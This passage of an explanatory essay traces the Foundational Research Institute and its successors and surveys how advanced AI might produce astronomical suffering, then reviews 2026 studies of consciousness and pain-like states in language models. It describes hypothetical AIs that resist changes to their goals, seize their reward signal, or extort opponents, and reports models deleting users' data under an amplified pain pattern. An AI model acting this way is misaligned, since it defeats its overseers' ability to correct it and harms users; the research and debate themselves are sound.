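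Tomasik remained closely involved for some years. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, interviewed him about consciousness in October 2016. Its notes, *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), list him as FRI's research lead.

FRI also had an early connection to the wider field of AI safety. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, announced its first AI safety research grants, including one to FRI researcher Kaj Sotala. Timelines does not give the amount, so it is hard to say how much the grant mattered to an institute with such a small budget.

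### The foundation and its paper on AI

In November 2015 GBS Schweiz transferred all its activities and funds to a new Basel foundation, the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, known in English as EAF. Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. EAF's charter commits it to improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible" and lists poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies as causes. The charter contains no claim that suffering matters more than happiness, so donors who cared about malaria or farm animals could support the foundation without accepting any of the views in Gloor's essays.

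EAF published a German-language paper on AI on 12 November, the same month as the transfer. Mannino signed it as the foundation's co-president. Three of his co-authors, David Althaus, Jonathan Erhardt and Gloor, worked for EAF. The others were Adrian Hutter, a physicist at the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, a well-known philosopher of mind at Mainz.

Much of the paper is general policy analysis that any think tank could have written. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) discuss self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and a forecast that computers could replace workers in 47 per cent of American jobs within 10 to 20 years. They propose that lawmakers require AI companies to invest more in safety, and that governments study a basic income or a negative income tax in case automation causes mass unemployment. For the longer term, they want public money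 for safety research and an international research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to reduce the risk of an arms race. They reject a ban on all risky AI research because they expect researchers would move to countries with lower standards.

The last chapter is more unusual. It asks whether machines could suffer, and uses four conditions from Metzinger's work:

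- The machine is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself.
- It can represent something as bad within that model, for example the frustration of one of its own preferences.
- It cannot recognise the model as a model, so that what it experiences feels inescapably real and happens, as far as it can tell, to *it*.

A chess program does not meet any of these conditions just by registering that it is in a losing position. The position is bad relative to the program's goal, but this does not show whether it is bad for anyone.

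Mannino and colleagues report a fairly solid expert consensus that machines could in principle be conscious, at least if their hardware has the same functional organisation as a brain. They cite seven works for this, which is few for a claim about expert opinion in general. They are more cautious about ordinary computers, and note that experts disagree about whether even a detailed brain simulation would be conscious. But they think it conceivable that many sufficiently complex computers will be able to suffer, and that people will make such machines in enormous numbers. A seemingly minor mistake, such as wrongly classing one type of computer as unconscious, could then produce an "astronomical" number of victims. They recommend that ethics committees oversee research on brain-like computers, as they already do for animal experiments. They also recommend that researchers avoid or delay creating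 artificial beings that can suffer, which would probably have no legal rights at first.

This is the idea of an s-risk, and it appeared ten months before Althaus and Gloor published their essay on the term. Tomasik had been writing about astronomical suffering since 2011, but on a personal website, mostly for readers who were already interested. Eight professors endorsed the German paper, though only its main points, including Malte Helmert, who taught AI at Basel, and Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich. Metzinger also talked about it in an interview, *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*, which later appeared in a book on the digital future. Readers could accept the paper without thinking that suffering outweighs happiness. Anyone who objects to the mistreatment of animals in laboratories, for example, could accept its recommendation on ethics committees.

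### Why AI should come first

People who already worked on farm animals could fairly easily come to worry about AI. In *Our Mission*, a page written for FRI, Gloor points out that attitudes to animals have improved greatly since crowds watched them being tortured for fun. But people now harm vastly more animals, because advances in veterinary medicine, nutrition and chemistry made factory farming possible. Gloor worried that something similar would happen with AI and space travel, on a far larger scale.

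That explains why an animal activist might worry about AI, but not why she should stop campaigning about canteens. Gloor argued that she should in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in November 2016 and revised up to 2019.

Gloor first argued that AI more intelligent than humans was likely enough to plan for. In a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Gloor thought the chance that machines would overtake humans this century was above 15 per cent, even on highly conservative assumptions. If programmers could not design such a machine directly, they might eventually copy a human brain into a computer, run many fast copies of it, and set the copies to work on AI.

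Gloor's account of the machine's goals follows Bostrom's argument about the paperclip maximizer. His own example is an AI built to minimise spam. It kills everyone who might send any and resists every attempt to change its goal.

Gloor sees this resistance as a reason for fear but also as an opportunity, and he calls AI "the ultimate lever through which to influence the future". Other achievements fade as societies change. The people who wrote the US Constitution still influence American politics after more than two centuries, which is about as long as deliberate influence lasts. A superintelligent AI might keep its original goals for millions or even billions of years, so improving those goals slightly before it is built could have an effect that lasts just as long.

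AI offers a way to influence the future, and it is also where the stakes are highest. An AI that settles space would turn more matter and energy into complex computation than any civilisation without AI, and some of that computation might involve suffering. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from a few rare, extremely bad scenarios, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. An altruist who considers only the most likely outcome would therefore overlook most of the expected suffering.

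Gloor asked altruists to choose projects by how they would affect a future in which AI is in charge. He did not want everybody to become an AI researcher, and thought this criterion might favour quite broad projects, such as spreading concern for the suffering of "weird" minds.

He anticipates the objection that he is using enormous stakes to make a tiny probability look important, as in Pascal's wager. He replies that neither advanced AI nor space travel requires new physics, and that it would be surprising if either proved impossible. This is a good reply to doubts about whether AI will come. If a future run by AI would contain a million times as much suffering as one without it, even a 15 per cent chance of that future would make the expected suffering about 150,000 times as great.

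Doubts about whether anyone can predictably improve the outcome are more damaging. If an altruist cannot tell whether her project makes a bad AI future more or less likely, its expected benefit is about zero however high the stakes are, and a canteen campaign with a small but reliable effect is better. Gloor acknowledges in "Our Mission" that even making sure a project reduces suffering instead of increasing it is far from trivial, and he concedes in the 2016 essay that spreading good values may achieve nothing if programmers cannot get any human values into an AI at all. His argument gives a strong reason to look for ways of influencing AI, but whether it justified moving money away from projects that already worked depended on what people found.

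### The money moves

EAF's accounts show how quickly the priority changed. The table leaves out grants to outside charities, which made up more than 60 per cent of spending in 2014 and 2015. Donors could choose the recipients, at least in 2014, so those grants are weak evidence of the group's own priorities.

| Project | Spending 2014 | Spending 2015 | Donations 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI (in 2014, all research) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 491,016 |
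| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 225,317 |
| REG | 47,812 | 75,166 | 203,694 |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 330,264 |
| FRI's share | 10% | 18% | 39% |

All amounts are in Swiss francs. The last column shows donations received, not money spent, so it is not strictly comparable with the others, but this difference cannot explain such a strong trend.

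The 2016 figures also suggest that the leadership was keener on the new direction than the donors who earmarked their gifts. Those donors gave FRI 14 per cent of their money, and REG and Sentience Politics 36 per cent each. The board gave FRI half of the 877,918 francs in unrestricted donations. However, it said that it had taken donors' preferences into account, and some people who wanted to fund FRI may have trusted the board to do it.

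Mannino left sometime after the 2015 paper. In announcing his departure, the Effective Altruism Foundation mentioned "strategic differences" with the management, his plans to write, and possible conflicts of interest with projects he wanted to start. The announcement is undated and does not explain the differences, so there is no good reason to connect his departure with the shift to AI.

EAF gave away or wound down much of its other work over the next few years. In 2018 it handed its community building in the German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups. Its research project on wild animals merged with another organisation in January 2019 and became the independent Wild Animal Initiative. By the end of that year, EAF described its mission entirely in terms of s-risks and planned to maintain REG without expanding it. EAF admitted it had not foreseen how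 much the change would alter its employees' daily work.

One of EAF's clearest successes came from its older agenda. It had launched a ballot initiative in Zurich on aid to poor countries, and as a result the city was raising its annual aid budget from $3 million to $8 million and tying the money to evidence of effectiveness. The extra $5 million a year was about five times EAF's own budget. EAF reported this in the same document that set out its plans for research on AI conflict, but it could report nothing nearly as measurable about that research. On Gloor's argument, this doesn't count against the research, since the effects that matter most would be the hardest to measure, but it meant that supporters had to take much more on trust.

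### Berlin, London and a new name

EAF began in Basel and later moved its headquarters to Berlin, where it had free office space, though the date of the move is not well documented. In Berlin it still relied mostly on donations from individuals who had pledged part of their income, and it had no significant institutional donors, according to *ANBI Information*, a page for the Dutch tax authorities and donors. It tried to avoid large differences in pay among its staff.

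In 2019 the headquarters moved again, to Primrose Hill in London, so that the staff could work more closely with researchers there and in Oxford. Some supporters objected, and EAF accepted that it had explained the decision badly. The team then had six people. For 2020 it budgeted $994,000 and expected to have the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees, with another $1.3 million in reserve. It also ran a fund for outside researchers, which made six grants worth $221,306 in its first application round. The fund had $600,000 left, partly because EAF had not managed to hire someone to help with grantmaking. By then Open Philanthropy had also begun to support the work, with a $1 million grant over two years.

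EAF thought the team lacked a research leader with academic experience. It chose Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who had written most of its new research agenda on AI and conflict.

When FRI became CLR in March 2020, the group also stopped using the EAF name except for its legal entities. The staff and their friends had considered more than 600 names. "Foundational Research Institute" had struck people as grandiose for such a small group, and British law restricts the word "institute". "Effective Altruism Foundation" was easy to confuse with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially in England. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the new name does not mention suffering because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The group put suffering in its tagline and mission statement instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About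 us* still gives the reduction of involuntary suffering as the group's main ethical concern.

CLR registered as a British charity in July 2021 and took over its own operations at the end of that year. EAF, the last of the Swiss organisations behind it, was in liquidation by December 2024 and stopped operating in 2025.

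## How advanced AI could produce suffering

Gloor's case for prioritizing AI depends on explaining how an AI could cause suffering when its goal is something unrelated, such as making paperclips. The group mostly argued that suffering could be a by-product, as it is on factory farms, where people want cheap meat and animals suffer in the process of producing it.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, sorted the possible outcomes by how closely the first superintelligence matches what its makers wanted. In "controlled AI gone bad", the makers get the AI they intended, but its goals are cruel or ignore some of the beings that can suffer. In a near miss, careful people try to give the AI good goals but make a mistake, and it might fill the universe with human-like beings in terrible conditions. The remaining category is uncontrolled AI, such as the paperclip maximizer. Some sources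 of suffering fit more than one category. For example, programs that suffer while doing research could be run by a paperclip maximizer or by an AI that faithfully serves humans but whose makers never considered the welfare of programs.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, presented these ideas in a peer-reviewed journal, *Informatica*. They argue that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as risks of extinction, although they only describe routes to such outcomes and put no numbers on them. They also distinguish three kinds of outcome:

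- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a minority suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Althaus and Gloor's 10^25 unhappy individuals among 10^35 happy ones would be an example.
- In a net suffering outcome, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, unhappy lives are still the majority after one counts everybody who will ever live.

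Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two in exchange for more happiness, but would want to avoid the third under all circumstances.

### Programs that do the work

In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that does one job, such as calculating the area of a circle. In *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik uses the word for almost any part of a larger system that takes in information, processes it and acts on the result as if it had a goal. He mainly means parts too simple to speak up for themselves.

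Gloor expects an AI that settles galaxies to rely on a fleet of "robot workers" and "robot scientists" for its extensive engineering. Tomasik had already described such scientists in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013). In his example, an AI trying to make progress in string theory divides some of its computing power among many research teams, which compete for more by producing good results. Each discovery could bring a team a small burst of pleasure or a moment's relief from constant discomfort. If the two designs work about equally well, a humane designer can choose the pleasant one with little loss, but an indifferent AI would choose whichever used slightly fewer resources.

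This would fill galaxies with suffering only if such programs can suffer, if suffering makes them at least slightly more useful or easier to build, and if the AI has no goal that counts against causing suffering. Sotala and Gloor support the second condition by pointing out that evolution produced pain in many kinds of animals, so pain might be the simplest way to steer behaviour. Gloor had earlier called this weak evidence, and thought it unclear whether the programs would perform best if they sometimes suffered. The evidence does seem weak, because evolution could only make small changes to existing animals, while a superintelligence would have many more designs to choose from.

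Sotala and Gloor also suggest why the workers might have pain without pleasure. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills, strength and friendships. An AI running a command economy might need its workers to react to problems but have little need for them to develop themselves.

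In Tomasik's dialogue, a sceptic called Alice objects that feelings evolved in animals that compete with one another, whereas the parts of an AI all serve one goal. Tomasik replies that processes inside the human brain may compete too, and that consciousness may not need competition. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all its parts, much as a news agency sends a story around the country. By that standard, newsrooms and stock exchanges might be slightly conscious. Tomasik doesn't know whether they are, but says he would take the possibility seriously. Many readers will conclude that the standard is too loose.

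Tomasik also worried that simulated people might live in bliss while their minds contained simple processes that suffered, such as signals that lose the competition to control a person's next action. If such processes matter morally, treating people well would not be enough, and the total amount of computation might be the best guide to how much suffering a future contains. He was undecided about whether processes this simple deserve much concern.

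### Simulations and experiments

A superintelligence might want to know how common aliens are and what they are likely to value. Gloor suggests that it could find out by running Darwinian evolution many times on planet-sized computers. The victims of these simulations would mostly be wild animals. A superintelligence might also simulate people to study their psychology and delete them afterwards, which Bostrom calls "mind crime".

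Of all the mechanisms, repeated simulation of evolution fits the definition of an s-risk most directly. One faithful rerun of life on Earth would contain as much suffering as Earth's history so far, and a thousand reruns would contain a thousand times as much. But the simulations would have to be detailed enough to contain minds, and an AI would have good reason to leave out detail to save computing power, just as weather forecasters get useful results without tracking every molecule of air. Alice suggests that mathematics might replace much of the simulation. Tomasik finds it hard to imagine how mathematics could solve very specific problems without computing the process in detail, though he admits that this may be a failure of his imagination.

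Human descendants might also run simulations, sometimes for purposes other than gathering information. In his 2011 essay on future suffering, Tomasik mentions simulated pets and simulated nature for people to admire. He thinks humans might be more likely than aliens to simulate beings that can suffer, because humans would tend to simulate creatures like themselves.

The same essay predicts that an intelligent paperclip maximizer would do science, including laboratory experiments on sentient creatures. It might study how minds work by building variations on them, or by keeping living animals or people. An AI would do this only if it had something to learn from minds and no easier way to learn it. An AI that expects to meet aliens might want to understand them, but one that has killed everyone on Earth and doesn't expect to meet anyone else has much less reason to study psychology.

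### War and extortion

If the universe contains enough life, AIs that spread through space will eventually meet. Gloor thinks they might agree on a compromise or fight over resources. Rival AIs could also come from Earth.

Tomasik worries that an AI could cause suffering by planning a war as well as by fighting it. Some game-playing programs choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. An AI planning a war could simulate battles in a similar way. If the simulated soldiers or robots were detailed enough to suffer, and the AI ran a million such battles, most of the suffering might occur before the war began. As with evolution, this depends on whether the AI needs that much detail to make a good decision.

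Extortion is different because the AI would create suffering on purpose. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence in conflict with another party that cares about suffering. It creates, or threatens to create, huge numbers of suffering minds to make the other party give in. Worse suffering makes a stronger threat, so an AI might design minds to suffer as intensely as possible. But the AI must expect the threat to work, so it would have no reason to threaten an opponent that was indifferent to suffering or known never to give in. Giving an AI compassionate goals could therefore make it a target. CLR's later research on AI and conflict dealt with such problems.

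### People who get what they want

In Gloor's first category, the AI works as its makers intended. He gives the example of an AI that ignores the suffering of animals and programs because its makers care only about humans. Religious fundamentalists might build an AI to punish sinners. Or the makers might give every living person a planet or a galaxy and let them do as they please there. If one in a million of the eight billion owners were a sadist, sadists would control 8,000 worlds.

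Sotala and Gloor add cases that would require better technology but not superintelligence. A society that wants criminals to suffer could keep them alive indefinitely and torture them. Computer game players already kill thousands of simulated opponents each. If future opponents could feel pain, a popular game might contain far more victims than players. People have enjoyed watching cruelty before, as Roman crowds did at gladiator fights.

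Suffering could also spread without anyone choosing it. Bostrom considered a future in which brain uploads, working copies of human brains in computers, compete for jobs and do almost nothing else. He pointed out that anxious or unhappy uploads might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor wellbeing.

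One argument against these concerns is West's 2017 claim on the EA Forum that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". He argued that farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is the cheapest way to make meat, and that the suffering would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate cruelty in the future, but a weaker reason to expect less suffering from indifference, because people who are merely lazy won't check whether the cheapest method causes suffering. West acknowledged that efficiency could also lead to game worlds full of sentient characters.

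### Why an easily satisfied AI might be worse

Gloor noticed that in all his examples of uncontrolled AI, the suffering comes from what the AI does to reach its goal. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might use programs that can suffer, even though the paperclips cannot. The amount of suffering may therefore depend on how many resources an AI can spare for activities other than its final goal, an idea Gloor credits to Carl Shulman.

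An AI with a modest goal could cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AIs each control 1,000 units of matter and energy. The first is a paperclip maximizer. Any resources it uses for other purposes reduce the number of paperclips it can make, so it might use 50 units for machinery, planning and simulations, and turn the other 950 into paperclips. The second is what Gloor calls a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. It would also seek as many resources as possible, because more resources bring more safety, but it has no competing use for them. It could use almost all 1,000 units to guard the paperclip and simulate potential attackers. If the same small share of such activity involves suffering in both cases, the protector causes about twenty times as much.

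Gloor thought this particularly relevant to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. DeepMind had recently achieved great success with this method. An AI whose only goal is reward might take control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum, which researchers call wireheading. It would then resemble a paperclip protector, except that it would guard the signal instead of a paperclip.

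The protector would not necessarily be worse. Turning galaxies into paperclips might require far more robots than guarding one paperclip. A protector might also eventually learn nothing new from further simulations. Gloor himself mentions that protectors could be easier to bargain with, and might take on some of the maximizers' work in return for benefits.

A well-meaning AI could also allow suffering when preventing it would set back its other goals. A classical utilitarian AI would prefer its robots not to suffer, but it might keep using them if switching to robots that suffered less would delay the creation of vast numbers of happy minds. Gloor thought that such an AI, if it took other people's values into account, might be able to remove most of this suffering by giving up at most about 15 per cent of the happy simulations.

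### If software cannot suffer

Most of these mechanisms require software that can suffer. The table separates the victims who depend on that assumption from those who don't.

| Mechanism | Possible victims if software can suffer | Possible victims if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Subroutines | Worker and research programs | None, unless the AI makes workers from living tissue |
| Simulations | Simulated animals and people | None |
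| Experiments on minds | Artificial minds | Animals or people kept for study |
| War and extortion | Simulated fighters, digital hostages | Living bystanders and hostages |
| Cruel or indifferent people | Game characters, brain uploads | Wild animals on settled planets, prisoners |

Tomasik worries that people will spread wild animals beyond Earth by making planets such as Mars habitable or by sending capsules of simple life to distant ones. The suffering on a few thousand planets with histories like Earth's would be enough to count as an s-risk.

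However, AI plays only a small part in that scenario. Tomasik notes that making a planet habitable would probably take thousands of years, and he expects digital intelligence, which does not need habitable planets, to arrive much sooner. Animals also use very little of the available energy. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a civilisation that captured the rest could run far more computation than living things do.

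If software cannot suffer, an uncontrolled AI that killed everybody would probably cause little suffering afterwards, because it would have no obvious reason to breed animals. The remaining danger would come mostly from what people choose to do, and the group would lose much of its argument for working on AI.

### Tomasik's view of consciousness

Tomasik believes that software can suffer, but his reasons also lead him to conclusions that few people accept. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), he asks the reader to imagine describing a human brain to a stranger in complete physical detail, without words like "feeling" or "awareness". The stranger would probably decide that the brain was not conscious. Tomasik argues that because the stranger would be wrong, people should not trust the same intuition about an insect or a program.

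In his view, consciousness is what certain computations are like from their own perspective. He finds no sharp boundary in the brain between conscious and unconscious computations, so he thinks consciousness comes in degrees. He uses "computation" to mean any process that leads from one state to another in a lawlike way. That includes every physical process, and he accepts that his view is a kind of panpsychism, in which everything is conscious to some tiny extent.

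Tomasik expects pain to consist of operations such as classifying something as bad, focusing attention on it, forming unpleasant memories of it, learning to avoid it and trying to escape it even when that means giving up something else. The more of these operations a program performs, the more he would care about it. He would also consider how the program works internally. A program that looked up every answer in a gigantic table might talk exactly like a person, but he thinks its consciousness would be much shallower.

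He also thinks that what counts as conscious depends partly on how people choose to use the word. He compares asking whether a digital mind is conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat from is a table. Someone can know everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table.

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Tomasik for Open Philanthropy in 2016, agreed with him that consciousness is physical and has no sharp boundary, but denied that everything is conscious to some degree. Open Philanthropy's published notes illustrate Tomasik's view with a human who fits the concept of consciousness 99 per cent and an electron that fits it about 0.01 per cent. Muehlhauser called this "pan-everythingism about everything". He pointed out that someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel even slightly fond of sea slugs, although the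 two concepts are only a finite distance apart.

Tomasik answered that poor fits start to matter when there are enough of them. If moral weight were proportional to fit, the universe's roughly 10^80 electrons would together count for as much as about 10^76 people, and nothing that happened to humans or animals would matter by comparison. Tomasik gives electrons far less weight than that, but has no exact figure. He dislikes the idea that physics might outweigh everything else he cares about, so he divides his concern among several theories, some of which count only complex creatures.

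The choice of measure makes a large difference even for ordinary animals. Tomasik considers rough methods such as counting neurons or taking the square root of that count. A bee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a bee counts for about 1/86,000 of a human by the first method and about 1/300 by the second. For programs, he tentatively suggests comparing their length or number of steps with those of a general AI modelled on the brain. No known experiment would show which measure is right.

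Sotala and Gloor's paper does not depend on Metzinger's theory that suffering requires a particular kind of self-model. They treat the requirements for suffering as a major unknown, and observe that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI is likely to create by accident. If Metzinger is right, such programs may be much rarer. Estimates of how many victims an AI might have therefore depend heavily on what a program needs in order to suffer, and the group had no agreed answer to that question.

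### Mike Johnson's objection

In July 2017 Mike Johnson, of the Qualia Research Institute, argued that Tomasik's theory left FRI with no fact about suffering to measure. Johnson's own institute was looking for a mathematical description of conscious experience. He noted that Tomasik thinks many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky, who also sees the mind as computation, was confident that they don't. Johnson asked how the two could ever settle this disagreement if no fact decided it, and how anyone could settle the harder cases of simulated brains and worker programs.

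Johnson also argued that there is no objective answer even to which computation a physical object is performing. Someone could shake a bag of popcorn and interpret the moving pieces as matching, step by step, a simulation of a person being tortured, while another interpretation would match them to something harmless. Tomasik himself had written that computations depend on an observer's interpretation. Johnson concluded that a theory of this kind gives no way to determine whether shaking the bag tortured anyone.

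Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, replied that the word "table" is vague in the same way and causes no trouble. Johnson answered that a word like "table" gets its meaning from familiar uses, and that FRI wanted to use "suffering" in very unfamiliar ways. This seems a fair answer, because a mistake about whether programs suffer, unlike a mistake about tables, could on FRI's own account lead to an astronomical amount of suffering.

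The popcorn argument is weaker. One commenter cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's test of whether access to an object helps anyone solve a problem faster. A computer helps, but the popcorn does not, because whoever devises the interpretation has to do all the work of the simulation. The test gives FRI a reason to ignore the popcorn, but it does not determine which real computations involve suffering.

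Other replies concerned how much the institute depended on Tomasik. An FRI researcher wrote that none of his three papers in progress assumed Tomasik's theory. A colleague added that the team had included people who believe there are objective facts about experience. Tomasik himself said that his concern came from a visceral feeling about extreme suffering, and that he would still have that concern even if consciousness turned out to be an objective property.

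Johnson's criticism seriously weakens any attempt to say exactly how much suffering a future contains, but it weakens the worry itself much less. If there is an objective fact about who suffers, as he believed, then there is also a fact about whether software can suffer, and if it can, an s-risk from software is possible. Johnson's own theory was that the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of a mathematical object that describes it, though he acknowledged that he did not yet know whether the theory's predictions were right.

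### Research on current AI

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, can talk fluently about feelings, which no program could do in 2017. Researchers have begun to study whether they have any.

Two recent papers try to combine the competing theories of consciousness into an overall probability that an AI system is conscious. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence is against LLMs from 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and that it is much stronger against simpler AI systems. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) got probabilities for current LLMs ranging from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent, depending on their assumptions. They warn that this spread measures how much the assumptions matter and is not an established range.

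The most important assumption is about what consciousness depends on. Some theories say that the right computations are enough. Others require a particular physical structure, a living body that maintains itself, or such a body in contact with its surroundings. An LLM can look like a promising candidate for consciousness by the first standard and a hopeless one by the last, even if everyone agrees on what it does. This is the premise about software again, and experts are still divided on it. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers two versions of the view that computers are made of the wrong stuff and finds neither entirely compelling. Even if the view is correct for familiar kinds of computer, a superintelligence might build very different ones.

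Chandaria and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, also cite Metzinger. He had warned in EAF's 2015 paper that people might create enormous numbers of machines that suffer.

Asking models whether they are sentient does not settle the question, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked several openly available models many questions about sentience, then used other programs to check for signs that the answers were untruthful. The models did not claim to be sentient, and the researchers found no evidence of concealment. A model could still be sincere but mistaken, if those terms apply to models.

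Suffering requires not only consciousness but also states that feel bad. Several teams have therefore looked for states in AI models that play the same role as pain or pleasure, whether or not the models feel them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three of these studies. In one, Anthropic researchers identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions. The main difference among the patterns closely matched people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But the model used largely the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, as one would expect if it represented emotions without feeling them.

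Another team showed pairs of conversations to 56 models and asked which of the two had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. Williams objects that results like these could reflect preferences, value judgments or role-play, and that researchers have not yet tested several important features of pleasant and unpleasant states. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues more confidently that states resembling welfare already exist in AI systems and that, whatever their moral significance, they matter for safety because they influence behaviour.

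*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) is the study that bears most directly on suffering. It compared how 25 models processed sentences about pain with how they processed sentences about fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and other subjects. It found a pattern of internal activity specific to pain in every model. The pattern became stronger when someone directed harm at the model, such as by repeatedly rejecting its work, but not when a user described their own suffering. This is closer to what one would expect of real pain than the Anthropic result was, since pain happens to oneself.

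Tagliabue and colleagues then strengthened the pattern artificially and gave some of the models a choice of buttons. These models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's data or their own data in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent normally. They did so even when the button offered them nothing. Their choices look more like a breakdown of their usual reluctance to do harm than like an animal's attempt to stop its pain. Tagliabue and colleagues do not claim that the models suffer.

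The pattern's origin may matter more for the argument about subroutines. The pattern was about as clear in the smallest models as in the largest, and it was present before their makers trained them to act as assistants. The models apparently acquired it by learning to predict human writing, so an AI can develop some representation of pain without anyone intending it to. But a superintelligence's worker programs might never learn from human writing, and the evidence that they would need pain for their work is still the analogy with animals.

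Chandaria and colleagues raise a different concern. Many of the proposed markers of consciousness are also useful for general intelligence, so on some theories AI may become a stronger candidate for consciousness as it becomes more capable. They call this the most speculative part of their report. If it is right, an AI that needed capable workers might find it hard to build ones that were certainly unconscious, although it could still try to build ones that did not suffer.

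## Whether human survival and aligned AI mean less suffering

Most AI safety researchers want humanity to survive the arrival of advanced AI, and they want to "align" that AI by giving it goals that match human values. A suffering-focused altruist can't assume that either would reduce suffering, since the surviving humans might themselves fill galaxies with it. The group never fully settled the matter. Tomasik remained unsure whether the overall effects were good or bad, while Gloor supported alignment work, with reservations about how people do it.

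### Whether settling space adds suffering

In his essay on future suffering, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He accepts that colonisation would plausibly also increase happiness, and that some people think the happiness would make up for the suffering.

Tomasik reached this view by listing ways in which settlers might reduce suffering and asking whether they might also do the opposite. Pearce, for instance, has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea, but nobody has found any such animals, most life elsewhere may be bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone. Settlers could instead spread Earth's animals, which certainly exist, and scattering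 small capsules of life is easier than sending probes that could manage a foreign ecosystem.

Tomasik would expect space settlers to increase total suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering wildlife and the settlers were determined to help, because they could run far more computation than living things do. If they ran a billion times as much as the wildlife had, they would reduce the total only if each unit of computation contained less than a billionth of the suffering it did in the wildlife. The argument depends on suffering being a common by-product of computation, and it is weak if most useful programs feel nothing.

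Tomasik also describes a way that space settlement might reduce suffering. He gives perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would decide that suffering is extremely widespread in ordinary physical processes. In that case the universe would be full of suffering even without settlers, and only a very advanced civilisation could reduce it.

Some people are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence to discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that a moral truth exists. Even if one does, he sees no reason a superintelligence would have to care about it, since brilliant people today know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

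### If aliens would come instead

If humans don't colonise space, aliens might do so later. Tomasik compares the two outcomes using invented numbers, in which humans who keep their humane values cause 0.5 units of suffering and typical aliens cause 1. If P is the chance that aliens will come when humans don't, staying at home leads to an expected P units of suffering. Colonising therefore causes less suffering in expectation whenever P is greater than 0.5.

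This assumes that humane people stay in charge. A rogue AI might replace them, or competition might favour descendants who give up leisure, friendship and compassion in order to expand faster. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld suggested a less obvious danger, which is that an AI ruling the whole Earth might fear alien rivals and hurriedly build more powerful successors without being able to check their goals. Let Q be the chance that humane values lose control in one of these ways, and suppose that the result is then as bad as colonisation by aliens. The expected suffering from Earth's colonisation is

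Q × 1 + (1 − Q) × 0.5 = (1 + Q)/2,

so colonising is better only if P is greater than (1 + Q)/2. With Q at 0.5, the chance of alien colonisers has to exceed 0.75. With Q at 0.8, it has to exceed 0.9. Tomasik thinks 0.5 may well be too low for Q, considering how often the dominant powers on Earth have changed. He also finds it hard to be more than 75 per cent sure of alien colonisers when nobody has seen any, although he mentions an argument that they are quite likely.

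The threshold depends heavily on how much suffering the humane settlers would cause. If they caused 0.1 units instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.55, with Q still at 0.5. If they caused none, it would equal Q.

Tomasik himself added that a rogue AI might cause more or less suffering than typical aliens, and that aliens might lose control to one as easily as humans. If a rogue AI causes R units of suffering, and humans and aliens each have a 0.5 chance of losing control, the threshold becomes (R + 0.5)/(R + 1). That is 0.5 if rogue AI is harmless, 0.75 if R is 1 and 0.95 if R is 9. The threshold rises because the worse rogue AI is, the less it matters whether humans or aliens lose control to it, so one has to be surer that aliens would colonise anyway.

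Tomasik acknowledges that he left out several considerations. Humans might be worse than aliens because the minds they simulated would be more like their own. Several groups of colonisers might fight one another. If civilisations on different planets reason alike, a human decision not to colonise space might make it slightly more likely that others also decide not to, though he considers this point weak.

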